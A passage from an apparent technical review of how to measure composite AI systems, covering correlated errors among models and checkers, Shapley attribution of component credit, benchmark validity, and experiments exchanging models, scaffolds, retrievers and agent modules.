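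Steps are independent if each one's chance of success stays the same whatever happens at the others. The product formula also holds for dependent steps if p₂ is the chance that step 2 succeeds *given that step 1 did*, p₃ is the chance that step 3 succeeds given that steps 1 and 2 did, and so on. Component tests rarely measure these conditional chances. Suppose the company tests its drafting model on hand-picked passages and gets 95%. In the working assistant, the retriever counts as successful if the right passage is among the ten it returns, and the other nine may mislead the drafting model. The drafting model might succeed only 85% of the time after a successful retrieval, so the product of the two test scores would overestimate the assistant's success rate.

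Shared causes of failure have the opposite effect on a chain. Suppose 80% of questions are clear and 20% are ambiguous, and each step succeeds on 99.5% of the clear ones but only 77% of the ambiguous ones. Each step still scores 95% overall. But a 20-step chain now succeeds on 72% of questions, twice the figure for independent steps, because the failures are concentrated on the ambiguous questions. The chain fails on nearly all of those, but several failed steps in the same run lose only one question.

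Component scores therefore give only a range for the whole system's success rate. A chain cannot succeed more often than its weakest step, and it cannot fail more often than the sum of its steps' failure rates. For four steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the range is 80% to 95%, which is narrow enough to be useful, but for twenty such steps it is 0% to 95%.

Error recovery also breaks the product rule, because a failed step no longer ends the run. Suppose a checker catches half of the errors at each step, and the system then gets one more try with the same 95% chance of success. Each step now succeeds 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 97.4% of the time, and a chain of twenty succeeds 59% of the time instead of 36%. A checker that catches 90% of errors raises this to 86%. These figures are too high if steps fail because the model misunderstands the question, since it will probably misunderstand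 it again. Still, a long chain may gain more from a better checker than from better steps, and a test of the steps alone would not show this.

### Redundant parts and shared causes

Checkers that examine the same work provide redundancy if the system needs only one of them to notice an error. If three checkers each miss 20% of errors, and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same error 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But adding checkers also increases false alarms. If each checker independently rejects 5% of correct answers, the system will reject about 14% of them.

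Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate how often backup parts fail together. A risk handbook from the NRC, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a simple method called the beta-factor model. It divides a part's failures into those it has alone and those with a cause that disables every part in the group at once. If Q is the chance that one checker misses an error, and β is the fraction of its misses that come from such a shared cause, three checkers together miss

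((1 − β)Q)³ + βQ

of the errors. With Q at 20% and β at one half, this is 0.1³ + 0.1, or about 10%, more than twelve times the figure for independent checkers. Adding more checkers hardly helps, because the term βQ stays at 10% however many there are. A single checker that missed 10% of errors would do just as well as all three.

The model is crude, and plant operators have mostly replaced it with one in which a cause can also affect only two of three parts. Suppose half of each checker's shared misses involve all three checkers, and half involve just one other checker. The group then misses 5.9% of errors. The checkers' individual scores are the same in all these calculations, so only data on joint failures can show whether the group misses 0.8%, 5.9% or 10% of errors.

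The handbook also warns against assuming that parts from different manufacturers have different designs, a mistake that developers of AI systems could easily make. They could just as easily make the second mistake it describes, which is to treat a backup part's passing a test as evidence that shared failures are unlikely. Shared failures are rare enough that the backup would normally pass anyway.

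### Why AI components fail together

Suppose the research assistant uses one model to plan, draft and check, and this model wrongly treats a well-known series of battery prices as being in constant dollars. It may make the mistake when planning the comparison, repeat it in the draft, and accept it when checking. Telling the model to check carefully does not change what it learned about battery prices in training.

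Models with a common ancestor have much the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two related Llama models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. For two other models with no publicly stated connection, the figure was 99.9%. More accurate models in the study also tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so better models will not necessarily be more independent.

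Even people who work separately make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a small missile-defence program from one specification. In 1984 they ran each version on a million random test cases, and 23 of the versions succeeded on more than 99.9% of them. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and about half of the faults involved more than one version. Certain parts of the problem were hard, and the students went wrong in the same places. More than one student, for example, forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees, and checked only for an angle of zero.

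Programs written by AI agents also tend to fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) examined 48 such programs and counted 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Some of the overlap was between programs written by different agents and in different programming languages. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, so *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which covers twelve language models, adds a manual search for common patterns in the faults.

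Correlated errors greatly reduce the value of a panel of models. If the average correlation between the errors of *k* judges is ρ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of judges with that correlation could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. The judges were wrong 32% of the time on average, so roughly one in six of their errors was an error that all nine made. In some of these cases the models may have had a point, because Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer.

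Kohli's panel was already mixed, and mixing model families is the usual remedy. A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, helps to explain why it often disappoints. If two checkers accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

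If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both will accept 10.4% of false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate checker from another model family might lower the correlation to 0.3 and the share both accept to 8.8%. Halving both checkers' error rates instead, with the correlation still at 0.4, would lower that share to 4.6%. Gorbett and his co-authors tested 15 open-weight models, using two methods to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share was slightly higher for mixed pairs than for pairs from one family. A developer who gives up accuracy for more varied checkers may end up with a worse system.

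For three or more components, even the correlations between all the pairs are not enough to predict how the whole system performs. Suppose there are three checkers, A, B and C, and four equally common kinds of error. In one system, A and B miss the first kind, A and C miss the second, B and C miss the third, and none misses the fourth, so no error gets past all three. In another system, only A misses the first kind, only B misses the second and only C misses the third, but all three miss the fourth, so a quarter of errors get through. In both systems, each checker misses half of all errors and any two both miss a quarter, as two independent checkers would.

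In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of 330 competition mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. However, that 5.2% is only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

A system that picks one of its models' answers, whether by voting or by routing each question to one model, can score no higher than the share of questions that at least one model gets right. Such systems often score well below this ceiling because they cannot identify which model is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote got 84.3% and the best single model got 90.5%. Models that failed on the same question chose the same wrong option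 87% of the time on average, which allows a wrong answer to win the vote.

The ceiling does not apply to systems that can produce an answer none of their models would have given alone. A code tool helps here because an interpreter does not make a language model's arithmetic mistakes. Independent failures are probably easier to get from a different kind of component than from another company's model. But the language model still writes the program, so if it misreads the question, the tool will correctly run a program that answers the wrong question.

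### Interaction between components

Even perfect knowledge of when each component fails in one system may not carry over to another system, because components interact. Suppose the company tries a better retriever with two language models and gets these scores:

| | Old retriever | New retriever | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 72% | +12 points |
| Model B | 70% | 64% | −6 points |

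Perhaps the new retriever returns longer passages, which help model A but distract model B. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two changes:

interaction = (A with new − A with old) − (B with new − B with old)

Here it is 12 − (−6), or 18 points. If the new retriever had the same effect on both models, it would be zero. (Some textbooks divide this contrast by two.)

The new retriever adds 3 points on average, but its effect on each model differs from that average. Choosing the components one at a time can also lead to a worse system. If the company uses model B and tests the retrievers first, it keeps the old one. If it then compares the models with the old retriever, it keeps model B and stays at 70%. To reach 72%, it would have to switch to model A and the new retriever at the same time.

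The new retriever helps model A and hurts model B on any scale that keeps the four scores in the same order. Changing the unit of measurement therefore cannot remove this interaction, although it did remove the one in which a retriever added more percentage points to a weak model than to a strong one.

Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating an average effect. If the company uses 200 different questions for each cell of the table, the standard error of the interaction is about 6.6 points, against 3.3 for the average effect of the retriever. That is small enough to make an interaction of 18 points clear, but not one of 6. Halving the error would take four times as many questions, though using the same questions in every cell usually reduces it too. With two options for each of its six components, the research assistant also has 15 possible interactions between pairs of components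 and 42 among larger groups. *CAFE* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) provides software for designing and analysing such tests.

### Sharing out a system's score

A developer may still want to know how much of a system's score each component is responsible for. Interactions make this difficult because the separate contributions do not add up. Take an agent with a planner, which decides what to do, and an actor, which does it. Let *v* be the agent's score when it has upgraded versions of the components named in brackets and default versions of the rest:

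- v(none) = 20
- v(planner) = 30
- v(actor) = 40
- v(both) = 70

The new planner alone adds 10 points and the new actor alone adds 20, but together they add 50. The other 20 points appear only when both are present, so it isn't obvious which component to credit for them.

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a system's gain in score among its components. Four conditions determine the shares. The shares must add up to the whole gain. Components that contribute equally in every combination must get equal shares. A component that never changes the score must get nothing. If a test's score is the sum of the scores on its two parts, a component's share for the whole test must be the sum of its shares for the parts.

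The last condition lets us split the gain into three pieces and divide each one separately. The planner gets the 10 points that depend on it alone, and the actor gets the 20 that depend on it alone. Both components are equally necessary for the remaining 20 points, so each gets 10. The planner's Shapley value is therefore 20 and the actor's is 30, which add up to the gain of 50.

There is another way to get the same result. Add the components in every possible order, note how much the score rises when each one arrives, and take the average. The planner adds 10 if it comes first and 30 if it comes after the actor, for an average of 20. The actor adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, for an average of 30. For *n* components, the value of component *i* is

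φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other components, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of components in the set. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. The second is what *i* adds to them.

Shapley values depend on the default components, which are easy to forget once the values are in a table. Suppose the developer had used a better default planner, so that v(none) is 28 and v(actor) is 62. The other two scores stay the same because those versions of the agent use the new planner instead of the default. The new planner now adds 2 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value falls from 20 to 5, while the actor's rises from 30 to 37. Both values change even though the finished agent has the same components and still scores 70. A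 published Shapley value therefore needs a description of its baseline. For example, the baseline modules in CapaBench, the benchmark in *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), all run on the small model Llama3-8b.

The mix of tasks matters just as much. The original four scores could be averages over equal numbers of short and long tasks:

| | none | planner | actor | both | Planner's value | Actor's value |
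|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 30 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Long tasks | 10 | 30 | 20 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Average | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 20 | 30 |

The planner is useless on short tasks and more valuable than the actor on long ones. If 80% of the benchmark's tasks were long, the planner's value would be 32, higher than the actor's. If 80% were short, the planner's value would be 8. Each figure is correct for the mix of tasks it was calculated from.

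An exact calculation also needs a score for every combination of default and upgraded components. A system with n components has 2ⁿ such combinations, which is 16 for four components, 1,024 for ten and 1,048,576 for twenty. With 200 tasks and three runs of each, testing ten components would take 614,400 runs, although reduced designs can avoid testing every combination.

Even an exact Shapley value is more useful for summarizing where an improvement came from than for deciding what to remove. If a developer goes back to the default planner to save money, the finished agent's score would fall from 70 to 40, a loss of 30 points. The planner's Shapley value is only 20 because it also counts the planner's smaller contribution to an agent with the default actor, which the developer does not plan to use.

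### The benchmark as a chain

A benchmark for agents has components of its own. Someone, or some model, writes the tasks, another model may play the part of the user, and a program or a third model marks the result. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, treats these as three layers whose defects multiply:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ measures how closely the tasks match the ability the benchmark is meant to test, V₂ how closely results with simulated users match those with real users, and V₃ how well the grading agrees with an independent standard, such as human judgement. Each runs from 0 to 1. In one of Caban's hypothetical examples, a benchmark loses 30%, 20% and 25% of its validity in the three layers, which leaves at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban advises against basing important deployment decisions on a benchmark with validity of 50% or less without independent validation.

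The values are hard to obtain for real benchmarks. For τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents on simulated users, Caban sets V₁ at 0.62 because an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. V₂ is 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English and 0.80 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. But these two figures come from the retail tasks, so multiplying them by 0.62 would combine defects from different parts of the benchmark. Caban defines V₃ as agreement between raters, and τ-bench has no V₃ because it uses a fixed rule to compare the final state of the database with the expected one. A fixed rule gives the same result every time, even when that result is wrong. In Caban's example, a rule that looks for "Paris" in answers about the capital of France accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". Caban therefore calculates no total for τ-bench or the other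 benchmarks in the comparison.

Caban presents the formula as a conceptual model, without a proof, and assumes that the layers fail independently. He also writes that the product remains an upper bound when models from one provider work in all three layers, but the true value can exceed the product if the layers tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and each V is the share of tasks on which a layer works properly. 30 tasks are flawed, the simulated user behaves unrealistically on 25, and the grader is wrong on 25. If these faults are independent, about 39 tasks have none, which matches the product 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.75. If all the unrealistic conversations and grading errors occur on the 30 flawed tasks, the other 70 are sound. If the faults overlap as little as possible, only 20 are sound. Positive correlation is quite likely here, because a vague task can confuse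 both the simulated user and the grader.

It is unclear why anyone should multiply Caban's V's if they are not shares of tasks. V₁ comes from a distance between two distributions, and the other two are measures of agreement. Errors in different layers can also cancel out. For example, tasks that are too easy and simulated users who are too demanding could together produce a score close to what real users would experience.

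Caban's concern about using a single provider still holds, but for a different reason. If related models write the tasks, play the user and grade the answers, their shared habits may go unnoticed, and estimates of V taken from other benchmarks will be too high. So a shared cause can put the true figure above the product of the three values, while the values themselves are overestimates. Without data on joint failures, nobody can say which effect is larger. The formula is a useful reminder to check every layer, but its result should not be used to discount a score. It is better to correct for known defects directly. For example, if an agent scores 82% on a benchmark where 38% of the tasks require no action, and it passes all of those, its score on the remaining tasks is 44/62, or 71%.

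A benchmark can also share a cause of failure with the composite system it tests. Suppose the research assistant answers 80% of questions correctly, and the benchmark's grader normally misses 20% of wrong answers. The assistant should then score about 84%. But if the grader uses the same model as the assistant's checker, it will tend to miss the errors that the checker let through. If it misses 60% of those, the assistant scores 92%. Testing the grader on ordinary wrong answers would not reveal the problem, because its miss rate there is still 20%. The company would need people to mark a sample of the answers that both the checker and the grader accepted.

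Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that needs no human marking. They give two models a pair of opposite claims, exactly one of which is true, and ask about each claim separately. If both models accept both "battery prices fell faster than solar panel prices" and "battery prices fell more slowly than solar panel prices", they have shared an error. In their tests, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It cannot detect the rest, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because that looks the same as agreement on the right answer.

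## Experiments that exchange components

To find out how much a component matters, researchers can replace it, leave the rest of the system alone, and run both versions on the same tasks. Testing every combination of the options for several components is called a full factorial experiment, and it also shows how the components interact. The model and the scaffold are the obvious pair to start with, because a developer has to choose both and published scores are often listed with only the model's name.

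### Three models in three scaffolds

Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026), in *MASEval*, crossed three models with three scaffolds on three benchmarks, giving 27 configurations. The models were Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are similar in price and speed. The scaffolds were smolagents, LangGraph and LlamaIndex, which are software packages for building agents. Each benchmark supplied two sets of tasks. In MACS, several agents coordinate on business tasks. In ConVerse, an outside agent attacks the system during a conversation, and the score is the share of attacks that fail. The MultiAgentBench tasks are joint research and bargaining.

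Every scaffold had the same tools, division of labour among the agents, simulated users and scoring, and step limits were matched as closely as possible. The scaffolds differed only in each package's built-in defaults: its standing instructions, how it presents tools to the model and how it handles errors. Because the experiment compares packages rather than designs, it suits a developer who has already settled on a design and needs to pick a package to build it in.

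Emde and colleagues measured the model's influence by subtracting the worst model's score from the best model's within each scaffold, then averaging the three differences. They measured the scaffold's influence the same way, comparing the best and worst scaffolds for each model and averaging the differences.

| Tasks | Mean range across models | Mean range across scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| Travel (MACS) | 23.6 | 17.7 |
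| Mortgages (MACS) | 13.7 | 8.7 |
| Security, travel planning (ConVerse) | 16.8 | 20.1 |
| Security, real estate (ConVerse) | 17.6 | 16.0 |
| Research (MultiAgentBench) | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Bargaining (MultiAgentBench) | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| Average | 14.2 | 12.4 |

On the MACS travel tasks, Haiku 4.5 scored 90.4 in smolagents, 68.3 in LangGraph and 59.5 in LlamaIndex. The other two models each varied by only about 11 points, so more than half of the scaffold effect in the first row comes from Haiku. From smolagents to LlamaIndex, Haiku's score fell by 30.9 points while GPT-5-mini's rose by 11.2, from 59.8 to 71.0, which is an interaction of about 42 points. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on the scaffold used to test them, with Haiku 31 points ahead of GPT-5-mini in smolagents and 11 or 12 points behind in LlamaIndex.

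The traces show why GPT-5-mini had trouble with smolagents. That package forces the model to call a tool at every step, and GPT-5-mini responded by asking the user one clarifying question after another. After the five questions that MACS allows, the model got an error message saying that it had reached the maximum number of turns. It misread the message and tried again up to 23 times with the question reworded. It often used at least ten times as many tokens as the other models. This problem required both the rule about tool calls and the model's habit of asking questions. The combination did not always lower the score, though. On the mortgage tasks, GPT-5-mini did better in smolagents than in either of the other packages.

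### How the options decide the answer

Emde and colleagues conclude that the choice of scaffold matters about as much as the choice of model "within a capability tier". The qualification matters because they deliberately chose similar models. They expect a comparison across tiers, such as GPT-5-mini against GPT-5 Pro, to show larger differences between models. If they had replaced one of the three models with a much weaker one, the values in the first column of the table would have been larger, and the scaffolds would have looked less important even though they had not changed.

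Noise also makes the two columns look more alike than they are. If three true scores were equal but each measured score had a standard error of 5 points, the gap between the best and worst measured scores would still average about 8.5 points. Noise adds to the gaps in both columns, so it moves their ratio closer to one. Another weakness of the experiment is that Gemini 3.0 Flash simulated the environments, played the attacker and judged the answers while also being one of the three contestants.

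The effect of choosing the options is even clearer in Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, twice for each combination. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
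| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5. The scaffold accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model. But they had picked models that were nearly tied on a coding leaderboard, and had deliberately stripped the minimal scaffold of retries, checks and any way to compress a long context. Between the improved and the full scaffold, the gains were 9, 5 and 1.5 points. One should expect a ratio like 7.8 when the models are nearly equal and the scaffolds very unequal, and they do not claim that it holds generally.

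They also count six cases, out of a possible nine, in which two models swapped ranks when the scaffold changed. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one run in 200.

### Experiments that find little scaffold effect

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. It usually reports an agent's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time. METR mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds of its own. One is ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, looks at the result and acts again. The other is Triframe, in which an adviser suggests a strategy before each action, several copies of the model propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals.

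Critics suspected that the ReAct and Triframe scaffolds made models look worse than they are, since AI companies put far more work into their own coding tools. METR (2026) tested this in February by running Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe. It compared the scaffolds using the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the results and recalculates the time horizon. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which favors neither scaffold. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant. Claude Code might have needed more tokens than ReAct, so METR raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the result barely changed.

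This shows that two expensively developed scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, had no clear advantage over the simpler ReAct and Triframe, but not that scaffolds make no difference. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR chooses a scaffold for each new model on a small development set before the main test. The companies' tools were therefore compared with a scaffold that already suited the model. They were also working outside their normal conditions, because people usually supervise them and METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex still ended many runs by offering the user further work.

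Repeating the experiment with the newest models would be harder. METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, and its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Scaffolds with similar success rates can differ greatly in token use, and therefore in cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, the scaffolds' success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap was statistically significant. But the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also had its own typical way of failing, which was the same with both models. For example, runs in OpenCode tended to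 idle until time ran out, while runs in OpenHands tended to fail at verification or use up their turns.

The largest experiment, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), found the smallest average effect. It collected 60,112 answers from six models on four safety benchmarks, some directly and some through one of three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in the results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. With two of the scaffolds (a ReAct loop and an agent with a critic), average safety scores stayed within 2 points of those for direct answers. However, the questions were short and mostly multiple-choice, so the scaffolds had little to do. In the ReAct condition, only about a quarter of the runs with available data included a tool call.

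The third scaffold splits each question into smaller ones for separate workers and then combines their answers. It lowered safety by 7.3 points on average, partly because the workers mostly did not see the answer options. On questions about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average of these two changes is close to zero, even though each model's score moved by more than 16 points.

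In two other comparisons, the effect also depended on the model. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex on scientific work, and neither scaffold was consistently better. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed only the setting that selects the scaffold in a customer-service test, and GPT-4o's score changed by 26.7 points. The test had so few tasks that each was worth almost 7 points, so the change amounts to four tasks.

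The large and small effects can be reconciled. Scaffolds made a big difference when one of them lacked something the tasks required, as Zhang and colleagues' minimal scaffold did, or imposed a rule that one model handled badly, as smolagents did with GPT-5-mini. They made little difference to accuracy when all of them were competent, as in METR's test, or when the task hardly used them. This explanation is post hoc and rests on a handful of experiments, but it fits the leaderboard estimates in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), where the agreement between model rankings under different scaffolds ranges from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another. There is probably no general answer to how much scaffolds matter.

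### Whether better models depend less on the scaffold

If stronger models take over work that other components used to do, the choice of scaffold should affect their performance less. Starace (2026) preregistered this prediction and tested it in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, using five models on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. The three scaffolds were a ReAct loop, a plan-then-execute design, and a design that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. The table shows the gap between the best and worst scaffold for the three Anthropic models, from least to most capable. It excludes runs that failed because of a software fault at the provider.

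| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions (Level 1) | 25 points | 13 points | 3 points |
| Harder questions (Level 2) | 26 points | 22 points | 28 points |

The prediction holds on the easier questions but fails on the harder ones, where Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Factors other than capability also matter, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had gaps of only 4 and 6 points.

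The 28-point gap shrinks to 14 points if the faulty runs count as failures. Excluding them may be too generous, because the fault arose when a model fetched web pages, and questions that need such pages may be harder than average. The ReAct loop also had different tools (a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor), which could explain part of the gap. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores on the harder questions still differed by almost 11 points, with 86.0% for plan-then-execute and 75.2% for the three roles. Starace also turned off extended reasoning in every model, and a scaffold that makes a model plan may help more when the model cannot reason at length on its own.

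*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, suggests the opposite. In the published coding results it collects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while the later Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. But these results come from separate experiments, and the later models were tested with fewer scaffolds. Both sources' findings may be explained by the scaffold mattering less on tasks that a model can already mostly do, with newer models able to do more of those tasks. There is little evidence so far that the scaffold's effect is disappearing on tasks at the edge of a model's ability.

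### Exchanging the retriever

A scaffold combines many choices, so when two scaffolds perform differently, it is hard to say which choice caused the difference. Lukassen and colleagues exchanged smaller parts when they tested their CAFE software on a question-answering pipeline. They used 50 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, and put the paragraphs for all the questions into one collection of about 500. The pipeline could retrieve nothing, fetch the two best-matching paragraphs, or fetch twelve and have a language model pick the best two (reranking). It could use any of three models, and a final step could be on or off, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 configurations and 900 answers. A separate model marked each answer 0, 1 or 2.

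The final step was a dummy that returned the answer unchanged whether it was on or off. Its true effect was therefore zero, and an analysis that showed an effect would be faulty. Medical researchers use placebos for a similar purpose, and adding a dummy step takes so little effort that any exchange experiment could include one.

The analysis was meant to use a mixed-effects model, which treats each mark as a sum:

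mark = overall average + effects of the components + interactions + difficulty of the question + noise

The component effects are "fixed" because the testers care about these particular retrievers and models, while the question effects are "random" because these 50 questions represent others the testers might have asked. Without the question term, the analysis would treat 18 answers to the same hard question as 18 separate pieces of evidence. In this study, however, the software could not estimate the question term and used an ordinary analysis of variance instead. Omitting the term does no harm if the questions were about equally hard, but otherwise the significance tests could be misleading. The software's output includes a warning that they are unstable.

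For each component, Lukassen and colleagues report partial eta squared, the variation due to that component divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. It was 0.228 for retrieval, 0.052 for the model, 0.019 for the interaction between them and 0.000 for the dummy. They also checked the analysis by shuffling the marks at random 500 times, which removes any real effect. They then found significant effects 4.9% of the time, close to the 5% expected by chance.

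Averaging over the dummy step gives these mean marks:

| | gemma3-4b | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Retrieval | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.61 |
| Retrieval with reranking | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.78 |

The largest model leads the smallest by 0.77 without retrieval, but by only 0.19 with reranking. A small model can extract an answer from a retrieved passage about as well as a large one, but it stores much less information. An experimenter who compared the models only without retrieval would greatly overestimate the value of the larger one.

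Most of this narrowing comes from having any retrieval at all. The lead falls from 0.77 to 0.31 with plain retrieval, and the further drop to 0.19 with reranking could be chance. Lukassen and colleagues also fitted a model that treats the marks as ordered categories, without assuming equal steps between them, and found a clear interaction for the first change but none for the second. The large effect size for retrieval also depends on including a system with no retriever, which nobody would choose for questions like these. Among the systems that do retrieve, reranking adds 0.23 on average, and moving from the smallest model to the largest adds 0.25. For a developer who already has a retriever, the two upgrades therefore improve the marks by about the same amount, even though the effect size for retrieval (0.228) is more than four times that for the model (0.052).

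The dummy can also be used to estimate how much marks vary by chance, though Lukassen and colleagues do not stress this. Its two settings are repeats of the same system, and their mean marks differ by up to 0.08. The best configuration's mark of 1.78 is only 0.02 above that of the configuration with the middle-sized model, so it is no real evidence that the best configuration is better.

### Exchanging the roles inside an agent

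With CapaBench, Yang and colleagues exchanged the language models inside an agent. The agent has four modules, each a language model with its own instructions. Planning breaks the task into steps, reasoning decides what to do next, action turns that decision into a command, and reflection looks for the cause of errors. All four run on Llama3-8b by default. To test another model, they used it in every possible combination of modules, from none to all four, for a total of 16. They did this for nine models on more than 1,500 tasks, then calculated each module's Shapley value, which is its fair share of the gain over the default agent.

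The most valuable module varied with the task. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet took over all four roles, success on the mathematics problems rose by 65 points, 44 of which were attributed to the action module. Action accounted for 66 of the 80 points gained on formal theorem proving, while reasoning accounted for 46 of the 60 gained on command-line tasks. Reflection contributed little, with values ranging from −4 to 7 points across all the models and tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model that reflects without new information often cannot find what went wrong.

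Using a stronger model sometimes lowered performance. On a task of choosing flights for two people, Llama3-8b succeeded 19.9% of the time by itself, but the much larger Llama3-70B succeeded only 1.6% of the time when it filled all four roles, and its Shapley value for action was −27.5 points. The drop could come from a mismatch with the expected output format rather than poor judgement about flights, but the Shapley values are not enough to determine which.

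A practical test of the Shapley values is whether they help build a better agent. Yang and colleagues used them to assemble an agent for each kind of task from modules of different models.

| Tasks | Agent chosen by Shapley values | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 43.3 | 37.5 |
| Navigation planning | 74.4 | 71.9 |
| Ticket ordering | 67.2 | 62.9 |
| Mathematics | 83.8 | 86.6 |
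| Theorem proving | 86.8 | 85.3 |
| Robot cooperation | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Operating system | 60.8 | 60.8 |

The chosen agent won four times, tied twice and lost once, but this is weaker support than it looks. The winning margins were 1.5 to 5.8 points on sets of 110 to 333 tasks, so chance could explain some of the wins. In robot cooperation, Claude 3.5 had the highest value for every module, so the chosen agent used Claude 3.5 throughout and did not combine different models. The values also came from the same sets of tasks used to test the chosen agent, which tends to make it look better than it is.

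A more basic reason not to expect reliable predictions is that all the upgraded modules in each of the 16 combinations ran on the same model. The experiment shows how Claude's reasoning works with Claude's actions or Llama3-8b's, but not with GPT-4's. A mixed agent depends on these untested pairings, which could be why the mixed agent for mathematics did worse than the agent that used Qwen2.5 for every module.

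The weak default model, Llama3-8b, also limits the results because it dates from 2024 and was small even then. It succeeded 1% of the time on the operating-system tasks. With a current model as the default, the credit assigned to each module would probably be quite different. The individual values are therefore out of date, but the method can be repeated with a current default.

Yang and colleagues repeated the robot tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the default and checked what share of model pairs stayed in the same order for each module. The share was 92% for reasoning, 86% for action, 72% for planning and 58% for reflection; chance would give 50%. They report 85% overall, but these four figures average 77%. Rankings for the modules that matter most on these tasks seem fairly stable. But GPT-3.5 Turbo is also weak by current standards, so this is only partly reassuring.

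One result from Yang and colleagues suggests that testing components separately can be informative. They took single steps from successful algebra runs, gave them to each model in isolation, and had another model mark the responses. The marks correlated with the Shapley values at 0.81 for planning, 0.77 for reasoning and 0.67 for action. At least on algebra, models that did well at a step in isolation also tended to contribute more when they performed it inside the agent.

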